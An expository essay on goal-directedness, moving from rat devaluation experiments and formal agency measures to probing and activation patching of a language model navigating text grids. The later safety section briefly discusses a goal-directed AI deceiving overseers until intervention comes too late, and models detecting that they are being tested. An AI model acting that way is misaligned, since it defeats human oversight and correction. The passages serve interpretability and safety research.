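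Sensitivity to omission is weaker evidence that a rat knows the consequences of its actions than a drop in pressing after devaluation, when no food arrives during the test. In the omission test, the rats experience the new arrangement, so reward alone could gradually teach a rat without such knowledge to hold back. The overtrained rats' failure does show how slowly a well-practised response can adapt.

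### Belief, desire and planning

In the 1990s, Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine turned the two tests into a definition. An action is goal-directed only if it depends on both the knowledge that it brings about an outcome and a current desire for that outcome. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, call these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. They add that devaluation must work through the learned connection between action and outcome. A rat that became sluggish after an illness, for example, would press a lever less without meeting the belief criterion. Experimenters can rule this out by training a rat to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, then letting it eat its fill of pellets. If its actions are goal-directed, it should then prefer the chain.

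A formula shows how the criteria fit together. Let p be the chance that a press brings a pellet and q the chance that a pellet arrives anyway. Let v be the value that the rat places on a pellet and c the effort of pressing. Then pressing is better than waiting by:

(p − q)v − c

Suppose p = 0.1, q = 0, v = 10 and c = 0.2. Pressing is then better than not pressing by (p − q)v − c = 0.8. If the rat acquires an aversion that reduces v to zero, the result falls to −0.2, and pressing is no longer worth the effort. If the rat still likes pellets but free ones raise q to 0.1, the result is also −0.2. Devaluation changes v and contingency degradation changes p − q, so a rat that chooses its actions by this calculation will respond to both.

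Computer scientists call such a system *model-based*, because it consults a model of what its actions lead to. A *model-free* system instead stores a value for each action and adjusts it according to the rewards that follow. If Q is the stored value of pressing and R is the reward from the latest press minus the effort, a simple rule is:

new Q = Q + a(R − Q)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the system learns. After long training in the example, Q will be around 0.8. An aversion to pellets doesn't change Q, because Q summarises past rewards and contains no information about which food produced them. With a = 0.1, the system would have to make 16 unrewarded presses before Q fell below zero, whether or not it still liked the food. A system that uses stored values doesn't have to look ahead, but those values can be out of date.

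A planner's values can also be out of date. Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that rats kept pressing a lever for sugar solution after it had been paired once with illness, unless they had tasted it again before the test. Apparently they had to taste it again to discover that they now disliked it. The rats in the 1981 experiments had already had this chance, because they had eaten the pellets and become ill several times.

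Robert Rescorla later found that devaluation had an effect even when rats had not tasted the food again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suggest how to reconcile the results. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Making the rats ill once reduced the second action but not the first. In another experiment, tasting the solution again reduced the first action as well. The sight of food or a nearby source of it may affect the last step directly, while earlier steps depend on the food's remembered value.

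So a rat can fail the devaluation test and still have a goal. It may be pressing to get food it remembers as good, because it is still using the old v of 10 in the formula.

### Trying to create habits in people

If overtraining produces habits in rats, it should be easy to produce them in people. In a 2009 study, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to do so. After three days of pressing keys for snacks, people kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of training pressed less.

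de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to find an effect of overtraining, two of them in close replications of Tricomi's procedure:

| Participants | Reason to respond | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding shocks | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials |
| 72 | Avoiding loud noises | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials |
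| 43 | Winning coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials |
| 64 | Earning snacks | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| 51 | Earning snacks | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

In the first experiment, each wrist had its own signal warning of a shock, which people could prevent by pressing a foot pedal. After the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, responses to that wrist's signal fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist. Longer training made no significant difference. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but the people with the most training were no less flexible than those with the least.

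de Wit and colleagues did see people respond for things they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments. They just could not increase this by training people longer. One possible explanation is that the training was too short, since a diary study found that everyday habits take 66 days on average to form. Another is that people do form habits in the laboratory but can override them when they have time to think.

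Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, used Tricomi's task and also found no effect of overtraining. They noticed that most people in both training groups hardly adjusted their responses, and suggested that a single day of training had already made those responses habitual. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues propose instead that many of these people still wanted the food. Someone who is full may collect snacks to eat later, or may think the experimenter wants a high score.

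To prevent this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, then told participants that one of the two would now lose them money. The length of training again had no effect on how much people adjusted. Using a statistical grouping, the researchers classed 40 of the 52 people with long training as sensitive to the change, but only 31 of the 55 with short training. People who rated the devalued picture as more pleasant tended to adjust less (a correlation of .32), as they had in the earlier groups (.20 and .28). These correlations are modest, so failed devaluation probably accounts for only some of the apparent habits.

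Contingency degradation has not worked better. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, responding to a shape earned a reward 60% of the time and waiting earned nothing. Later, waiting earned a reward 90% of the time, so it became better not to respond. People who had been responding about 90% of the time cut that to 38% for a shape they had practised for 24 two-minute blocks and to 36% for one practised for only six. The other two experiments found no effect of overtraining either.

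Tasks that leave less room for deliberation have been more successful at revealing habits in people. When people had to answer very quickly, they made habitual errors that the same people avoided when they had more time. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that overtraining did increase habitual responding in a task that involved choosing between the arms of a maze. The effect appeared whether each trial had several stages or only the final choice. These results fit the idea that practice creates habits in people but planning usually hides them.

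De Wit and colleagues point out that someone may fail the devaluation test because of either a strong habit or weak planning. They cite two studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, while reliance on model-free learning made no difference. The test may therefore measure planning well and habit poorly, at least in people.

### What the test shows about representation

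*Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, in Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes Dickinson's definition of a goal-directed process, which requires representations of both the causal relation between an action and its outcome and the outcome's current value. Psychologists nevertheless apply the definition by watching behaviour, which is reasonable if representations are the best explanation of what they see.

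The 1981 rats had learned that the lever produced pellets and, separately, that the pellets made them ill. They had never pressed the lever and got a pellet they disliked. A machine like Block's could pass the test if someone had written an entry for this situation in advance, but evolution couldn't have prepared rats for levers, and their training didn't include the combination. The simplest explanation is that the rat had one state representing what pressing produces and another representing the food's value, and combined them. The second state could change without affecting the first, and it is hard to find two states like that in Watt's governor.

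Failing the test shows much less, only that the response during the test did not depend on the current value of the outcome the experimenter chose. The animal may be pursuing a different outcome, like the people who wanted snacks for later, or it may not have updated its opinion of the food.

An overtrained rat may also have a goal at a lower level. Nelson repeats a diarist's account of setting out to fetch his car and stopping on the way to put on his boots and gardening jacket, as if to work in the garden. Changing clothes didn't help him fetch the car, and he presumably had no wish to garden. But if one boot had stuck, he would probably have pulled harder. Similarly, the rat might climb over an obstacle to reach the lever. It would then be disposed to get the lever down, whether or not it still wanted pellets.

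Habits can also serve a higher goal. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) describes how an intention to open a door leads to many small movements that nobody intends separately, such as bending the fingers. A driver who stops automatically at a red light once had to decide to stop, and she can decide again if an ambulance is behind her. For Castelfranchi, an automatic response can include an expectation of its result without having that result as its goal. When the expectation comes true, it helps to strengthen the response, but it doesn't select the response. If so, finding a representation of food in an overtrained rat's brain would not be enough to show that the rat was pressing the lever to get food.

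The dispositional account can accommodate all of this if we specify which disposition belongs to which goal. An overtrained rat is disposed to press the lever in that box, and pressing normally brings food. But the rat would keep pressing even if it no longer wanted food, so "getting food" is a poor description of its goal in pressing, though feeding the rat may still be the habit's function.

### A thermostat with its dial turned down

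Turning down a thermostat's dial is a version of the devaluation test. Suppose the room would be at 16 degrees without heating. With the dial at 20, the simple heater gives 3.6 units of heat. If someone turns the dial to 15, the heater stops at once, without having to learn that the extra warmth is no longer wanted. An overtrained rat keeps working for food after it has stopped wanting it.

Giving a rat an aversion to a food is most like turning a thermostat's dial, because it changes the target. Feeding the rat until it is full is more like warming the room to the thermostat's 20-degree setpoint. The heater stops, but the setpoint is unchanged, so the heater will start again when the room cools. A full rat that ignores the lever may likewise still be disposed to get food when it next needs some. Both procedures count as devaluation because both reduce the food's current value to the rat,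 but only the aversion clearly removes a goal the rat would otherwise have had later.

The thermostat does not meet the belief criterion, because it has no information about whether its actions help to reach the target. A rat whose presses stopped bringing food would eventually press less, whereas a thermostat whose heater is unplugged on a cold day calls for more heat than before. Its heating is therefore not goal-directed by Dickinson and Balleine's definition. It doesn't fit their description of a habit either, because it responds to the current target.

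## A simulated mouse and mathematical measures of goal-directedness

AI researchers have tried to define goal-directedness mathematically, in a way that would apply to rats, thermostats and computer programs. A common illustration is a simulated mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in either the left or the right square, and the mouse moves one square in either direction. The question is whether a mouse that goes to the cheese wants it.

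### Comparing a goal with a list of responses

One can describe the mouse by listing its responses, such as "if the cheese is on the left, go left". One can also name a goal and assume that the mouse usually takes the best action for reaching it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system a *device* when they describe it by its responses and an *agent* when they describe it by its goal. They turn Dennett's intentional stance into a contest between these descriptions, which Bayes' rule decides. If a system is equally likely to be either before anyone observes it, then afterwards:

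probability of being an agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average over all the devices.

Suppose a mouse reaches a fork in ten different mazes and takes the branch that leads to cheese every time. Each maze contains cheese, water, a nest and a wheel. An agent wants one of these and makes no mistakes. Only an agent that wants cheese would make all ten choices, so A is 1/4. A device has a separate response for each maze, equally likely to be left or right, so D is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 99.6%. But if the mouse met the same fork ten times, and two of the four things were on the side it chose, A and D would both be 1/2 and the choices would not help tell an agent from a device.

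Orseau and colleagues think the thermostat is a similarly borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the setting". A Go-playing program is different, even if it only maps positions to moves without looking ahead, because listing all its numerical weights takes far longer than stating the goal of winning.

They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. It even counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because few simple lists of responses would have got it there.

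The result depends on which candidates the observer considers. One triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description won easily when Orseau and colleagues included agents that switch goals, but lost when they left these out.

### Changing what the mouse's actions do

A system's behaviour can also suit a goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues could mistake such a rock for an agent by considering only what a system actually does. They instead define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

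In their version of the mouse example, the floor is icy. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should start choosing left. One that still chooses right after many trials, in which it could have discovered the change, may just like turning right.

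The experimenter can also separate ends from means by handing out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, since it would not adapt if someone connected it to an air conditioner. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most AI systems trained by trial and error the same way. The training process would have produced different behaviour in a different environment, but the finished system usually no longer learns.

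They may be right that simple systems owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. But appealing to that process, like appealing to designers' intentions, doesn't distinguish a working thermostat from an unplugged heater off the same production line. The definition is also stricter than the dispositional account, which requires a thermostat to respond to cold rooms but not to a change in what its own signals do.

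### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score for how much better than chance one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal.

To calculate it for the mouse on an ordinary floor, one first writes the goal as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each result. Here, getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The next step is to imagine mice that pursue this goal with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single two-way choice, the probability that such a mouse goes to the cheese is:

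p = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

A mouse with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a large β almost always goes to the cheese. One then finds the β that best predicts the real mouse's choices. The score, in bits, is:

score = average of log₂(probability given to the mouse's actual choice) + 1

The 1 is there because predicting a two-way choice by tossing a coin gives an average of −1, so a coin toss scores zero. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is p = 0.8, and the score is:

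0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) + 1 ≈ 0.28

Predicting 90% would give only 0.21, and predicting 60% would give 0.15. The scores for other mice are:

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.28 |
| Never | 1 |

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 and 0.19 instead of 1 and 0.28.)

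A mouse that never goes to the cheese scores as high on goal-directedness as one that always does, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign can be added to the score if the two need to be distinguished. A mouse that makes ten two-way choices can score up to 10 bits, since more choices can provide more evidence of a goal. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score.

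The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one simulation, a player crosses a windy grid without falling off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, even a perfect player's score fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. When they had a program search for the utility function that best predicted the player, the score stayed high, because the player always went to the nearest target squares and so seemed to be aiming for those in particular.

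If researchers don't know the utility function, they can instead take the highest score over all the utility functions that depend on a chosen result. But this measure has trouble telling means from ends. If the mouse can eat only by reaching the cheese's square, MacDermott and colleagues' theorem implies that it scores at least as high for reaching that square as for eating. Kenton and colleagues' method could separate these goals, because an experimenter could seal the cheese under glass and see whether the mouse still went to that square.

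### Scoring a heater that is doing nothing

During the quiet hour, a working thermostat and an unplugged heater both leave a record of a room at 20 degrees with the heater off. Orseau and colleagues' method uses only the record, so an observer who considers the same candidate explanations for both systems must give them the same probability of being an agent. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, two idle systems can differ in whether they are agents, but the observer would have to change something to find out.

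MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a less obvious result. Suppose a controller either calls for heat or doesn't, and the utility is 1 for the choice that would bring the room closer to 20 degrees or keep it there, and −1 for the other choice. On a mild day, the right choice is not to call for heat, because heating would make the room too warm. The scores per choice are:

| Heater | Mild days only | Mild and cold days equally often |
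|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 1 |
| Unplugged | 0 | 0 |
| Dead sensor, always reads 20 | 1 | 0 |

The unplugged heater scores zero because its controller's signals have no effect on the room, so both choices have the same utility. MacDermott and colleagues prove that no system can score above zero for a result it can't affect. The measure can distinguish the working heater from the unplugged one even if neither ever comes on. To use it this way, though, the observer must know what calling for heat would do.

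On mild days, the heater with the dead sensor gets the maximum score because it happens to do the right thing. It differs from the working heater only in what it would do in the cold, and situations that never occur don't affect the score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might help distinguish true goals from ones that only fit the behaviour so far. MacDermott and colleagues' measure depends on what would happen if the system acted differently, while the dispositional account depends on what the system would do in different circumstances.

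### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on the mouse scenario. In one, the grid has no cheese, so no route is better than any other and a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one walking at random. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

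MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives zero in all three cases, because the available choices never differ in utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in the grid without cheese, zero is also the highest possible score, so every way of behaving is equally goal-directed. But a mouse that tosses a coin in the original grid also scores zero. It is more natural to conclude that these set-ups provide no evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Zero also seems right for the black hole, since the mouse's movements don't affect whether it falls in. If the mouse always took the quickest way in, assigning more utility to arriving early would give it a score above zero.

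The grid without cheese is still a problem if the mouse searches every corner, because the mouse may be trying to get something that isn't there, like the cat at the empty mousehole. Orseau and colleagues handle this case better because their agents can have mistaken or incomplete models of the world. A mouse that expects cheese somewhere has a reason to prefer some routes to others.

Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese, or just food, and it might want to eat it now or keep it for later. Further trials can separate some of these goals. If the mouse always runs to the food, whether cheddar or brie, the goal of getting cheese scores 1 bit. If half the trials offer only brie, the goal of getting cheddar scores 0.5, since it gives no reason to approach the brie. But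 someone can always propose a finer distinction that no trial has tested, just as Scheffler could always suggest another goal for the cat.

They also point out that the measure assumes a single decision-maker in an otherwise passive world. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's. Game theory can be used to analyse this, but the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't show that competing mice have no goals.

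Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score describes the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. This is partly right. MacDermott and colleagues agree that the choice of variables matters a great deal. They point out that any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is simply to perform its own actions, so they see little point in scoring a language model for the goal of producing the text it produces. Once someone has chosen the variables, though, the score doesn't depend on the observer's opinion, just as a car's speed relative to the road doesn't. For example, a mouse that goes to the cheese half the time scores zero for getting cheese.

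### Unwilling or unable

A mouse that finds the cheese only 80% of the time might not care much about cheese, or it might have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that doing well at a task shows more about ability than about goal-directedness, which they identify with the willingness to use one's abilities. They estimate a system's abilities separately, work out how well it could do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compare this with its actual performance.

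Suppose tests show that the mouse's nose points it in the right direction only 80% of the time. Guessing would succeed half the time, so the mouse's abilities allow an improvement of 30 percentage points over chance, and it achieves all 30. If its nose were perfect and it still succeeded only 80% of the time, it would achieve 30 of a possible 50 points, or 60%. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can make the same distinction if one treats the smell, not the cheese's actual position, as the information the mouse has. A mouse that always follows its unreliable nose then scores 1 bit instead of 0.28.

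Everitt and colleagues tested language models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that required them to combine several abilities. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, meaning they did worse than their separately measured abilities allowed. Comparing performance with ability may also help with the stone, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, because a stone can't fail to use abilities it lacks.

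However, an ability test also requires some willingness from the mouse. A mouse that doesn't care about smells may ignore them in the smell test too, and the experimenter will underestimate its sense of smell. When it later ignores the smell of cheese, it will appear to be doing its best. Offering different rewards in the ability test would help, but the experimenter can't choose them without knowing what the mouse wants.

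### Different beliefs and goals behind the same behaviour

A mouse reaches a fork with cheese on the left and water on the right, and turns left. It may want the cheese and know where it is, or it may want the water and think the water is on the left. Moving the cheese won't necessarily show which is true, because a mouse that follows the cheese everywhere might still be looking for water and mistake the smell of cheese for the smell of water.

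We need to know something about what the mouse believes to find out what it wants, and vice versa. If it wants water, it should change its behaviour after reaching the cheese a few times, provided it learns from finding no water there. The devaluation experiments relied on a similar idea, because they changed how much a rat liked the food without changing what it had learned about the lever.

Knowing the goal may not be enough to predict behaviour in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It wants as many patients as possible to be healthy, and it correctly predicts how each treatment affects ordinary patients. The AI then starts treating patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. An observer doesn't know which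 of two models of the disease the AI has learned:

| Treatment | Healthy, ordinary patients | Healthy with the drug, model 1 | Healthy with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything so far, so the AI has always chosen B. With the new patients, it will keep choosing B if it has learned model 1, but switch to A if it has learned model 2.

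The models can differ because only 40% of ordinary patients have good blood pressure without the drug. Treatment B works for all of these patients and A works for half of them. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if they had good blood pressure. With the drug, B could therefore work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%. The AI might believe that B is up to 80 percentage points better than A or up to 40 points worse. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's past behaviour can't narrow this range.

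The range would be narrower if the new situation were more familiar. Suppose 90% of ordinary patients already had good blood pressure, and the treatments worked for the same shares of them as before. Then B would work for at least 90% of the new patients and A for at most 55%, so the observer could be sure the AI would choose B. Watching the AI in several environments also helps. But if the observer knows that something about the patients will change but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule anything out from past behaviour.

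Uncertainty about the goal widens the range further. Suppose the AI is pursuing its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that this idea counts at least 90% of healthy patients as healthy. The AI might then consider B anywhere from 64 points worse than A to 82 points better. If the observer knows of no connection between the AI's goal and the patients' health, they can't rule out any preference.

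These limits don't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem about extracting a model from an agent's choices, because that theorem assumes the experimenter can give the agent many different goals. Levine describes a related theorem in which the goal is known, and the experimenter instead changes many parts of the environment and notes when the agent's choice switches.

There are similar results for discovering an unknown goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, always makes the best choice and copes perfectly with new environments, and if the experimenter can design those environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions, and mice wouldn't meet them either.

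### Why behaviour in other situations matters for safety

The AI researcher Adam Shimi accepts that behaviour is hard to interpret but thinks a definition of goal-directedness should still describe it. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he argues that people who worry about AI safety care about a range of possible behaviours, such as whether a system would resist correction. Even a definition based on internal structure would be useful to them only if the structure made some behaviours more likely than others.

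Shimi denies that this is behaviourism. He is happy to attribute beliefs and desires to a system, and thinks that studying its internal structure is probably the only practical way to find out what it would do in all the situations that matter. His position is therefore close to the dispositional account, since he treats internal structure as evidence of the system's range of behaviour. He admits that his position depends on whether anyone can describe the behaviour of goal-directed systems precisely enough, which nobody had done when he wrote.

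A reader objected that a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way to deceive people. Shimi replied that the system would eventually have to pursue its goal to achieve it. His reply supports his definition, because a deceptive system and an honest one would have to act differently in some situation. The reply is less reassuring about safety, since that situation may come too late for anyone to intervene, and Shimi was not sure that people could detect the deception earlier.

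The same thing could happen with a real mouse. If an experimenter claps loudly whenever the mouse approaches the cheese, the mouse may learn to leave the cheese alone until she goes out. She could watch it for weeks and give it a score of 1 bit for avoiding cheese. To discover that it wants the cheese, she would have to leave the room and film it with a hidden camera.

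## Language models examined by behaviour and from the inside

Language models raise the same problem as the mouse that leaves the cheese alone while someone is watching, because they can sometimes detect that researchers are testing them. But with a language model, unlike a mouse, researchers can make exact copies, put each copy in a different situation, and record every number it calculates.

A language model is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. When it processes a text, it uses the weights to calculate other numbers, its *activations*, in a series of stages called *layers*.

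Copying makes counterfactuals easier to test. An owner who offers a waiting cat some salmon can't go back and see what the cat would have done without the offer. With a model, a researcher can run one copy with the offer and another without it. (Models usually choose their words partly at random, so each test needs several runs.)

### Crossing a grid described in text

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They drew grids in text, using symbols for walls, open squares, the model's position and the goal square. They showed the model the whole grid and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time: up, down, left or right.

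The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide, and ranged from open spaces to mazes with no loops. The model attempted each of the 300 grids ten times. A move counted as correct if it was on a shortest route to the goal:

| Grids | Correct moves |
|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% |
| No inner walls | 100% |
| Mazes with no loops | 66.6% |

In a maze with no loops, only one of the four directions is correct at each step, so random moves would be correct 25% of the time. The model did much better than that even on the hardest grids. Its mistakes probably reflect limited ability more than a weak goal, since the instructions were the same for every grid and the mistakes became more common as the grids got harder.

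The researchers also rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's accuracy or success rate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose the model were better at moving right than left. If the original grids placed starts and goals at random, the goal would be on the right about as often before reflection as after it, so the average score would stay about the same. A stricter test would check whether reflecting a grid changes the model's performance on that grid more than repeating it does.

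### A key that opens nothing

In some grids, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key.

Only 2.8% of the model's moves in these grids were wrong. In open space, about half of random moves would also take the model closer to the key, so the 75% suggests a moderate attraction to the key.

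Another grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in time in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without the key, a difference of only about four percentage points. The preference for the route with the key is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model took that route when the key was absent.

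Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from texts about games to associate keys with progress. Another possible cause is the prompt, which explained how keys work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open the door, even when there was no door. Deleting those instructions from the prompt would help to separate the two explanations. If the model still went for the key, that would suggest a learned habit that persists even when the key is useless.

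An occasional detour is not enough to show that getting the key is a goal. One way to apply Powers's test is to put a wall between the model and the key. If the model went around the wall to reach the key, that would be much better evidence of a goal than a few steps toward it.

### Reading a map from the model's activations

The researchers used *probes* to find out what information about the grid the model had encoded. A probe is a small, separate program that learns to predict some fact from a model's activations. The researchers gave it the activations from just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of one square, and it predicted whether that square contained the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every square let them assemble a map.

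A linear probe multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results, while a nonlinear probe can combine its inputs in more complicated ways. The nonlinear probe was correct on roughly 70% of squares. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for the linear probe.

Arghal and colleagues infer that the model stores the map in a nonlinear form, but the linear probe, which took the coordinates as extra inputs, could only divide a grid into a few regions with straight edges. It couldn't have produced a detailed map of the walls even if the model had stored one in the simplest possible way.

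The nonlinear probe's score should also be treated with some caution. If a wall surrounds the grid, as in the example in the prompt, 40 of the 121 squares in an 11-by-11 grid are outer wall. A probe could get all 40 right from their coordinates and the size of the grid.

The probe's success in finding the model and the goal is more impressive, because their positions varied. Even on the largest grids, its top prediction for each was off by less than two squares on average. But it tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, and it was less reliable about inner walls.

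Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. Its accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% before the model reasoned about the grid to 66.5% afterwards, while the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%. The model may keep less information about the grid in an easily readable form once it has worked out what to do next.

Longer plans were much harder to read. The probe got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do this about 0.1% of the time, but routes often continue in a straight line, so a guesser who knew this would beat chance without reading any plan. To check whether the probe was solving the grids itself, the researchers also tried larger probes. These did not do consistently better, which suggests that at least some of the information came from the model.

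### Whether the map guides the model's moves

If the goal is to the model's right but the map decoded by a probe shows it to the left, moving left is a mistake on the real grid but sensible according to the map. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves were correct according to the decoded map, as were 82.5% of all its moves. We would expect this from a system trying to reach the goal with a slightly inaccurate map, much as a thermostat with a faulty sensor heats a room to the wrong temperature.

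However, about 87% of the moves were correct on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour slightly better than the map did. Moves that looked wrong on the map were usually correct on the real grid (86.6% of them on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest), so the model must often have had better information than the probe recovered.

Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they reduced a blurred map to a single position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions for each, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

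A map that fits the model's behaviour might still play no part in producing it. To test this, the researchers used *activation patching*, which replaces some of a model's activations during one run with activations from another. They chose pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal and required different moves. The model had chosen correctly on both grids in each pair. If the model used the map to choose its moves, replacing the activations that carried the map with those from the other grid should have made it choose the move that suited the other grid.

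Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once changed it, but only at certain places in the text. This doesn't tell us much about the map, because replacing all the activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. In another 144 attempts, where both grids required the same move, patching never changed the model's move, so the procedure was not simply disrupting the model.

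The failures don't prove that the model doesn't use the map. If several layers carry the same information, changing one of them may make no difference. The model also has access to the grid in the prompt. But nobody has yet shown that this map causes the moves it predicts.

Researchers have had more success with a simpler network. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They used probes to decode which squares held black and white tiles. They then altered the activations so that a black tile would read as white, and the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network used the information the probes had found.

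### From a map to a goal

Even a map that guided the model's moves would not reveal its goal. If the prompt had told the model to avoid the goal square, the model would still have needed to represent the square's location, and a probe might have decoded the same map. Similarly, a well-fed cat can remember a mouse without wanting it.

Chalmers argues that finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" in an AI system's activations does not show whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if researchers could decode a whole proposition, they would still need to know the system's attitude to it, such as whether it believes a war has started or aims to start one.

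Chalmers proposes a long-term project of *thought logging*, which would record as many of a system's beliefs, goals and similar states as possible as they change. During a chess game, for example, a log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. He does not expect any single method to produce such a log soon.

In many theories of representation, including the two Bechtel applied to Watt's governor, what a state represents depends on the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. Use matters more for goals, because a goal state often represents something that hasn't happened. Chalmers discusses a principle that says, roughly, that a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if the system's beliefs were true.

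Probes detect information, which makes them better suited to finding beliefs than goals. Researchers can train a probe to find walls because they know where the walls are, but to train one to find goals, they would need systems whose goals they already knew.

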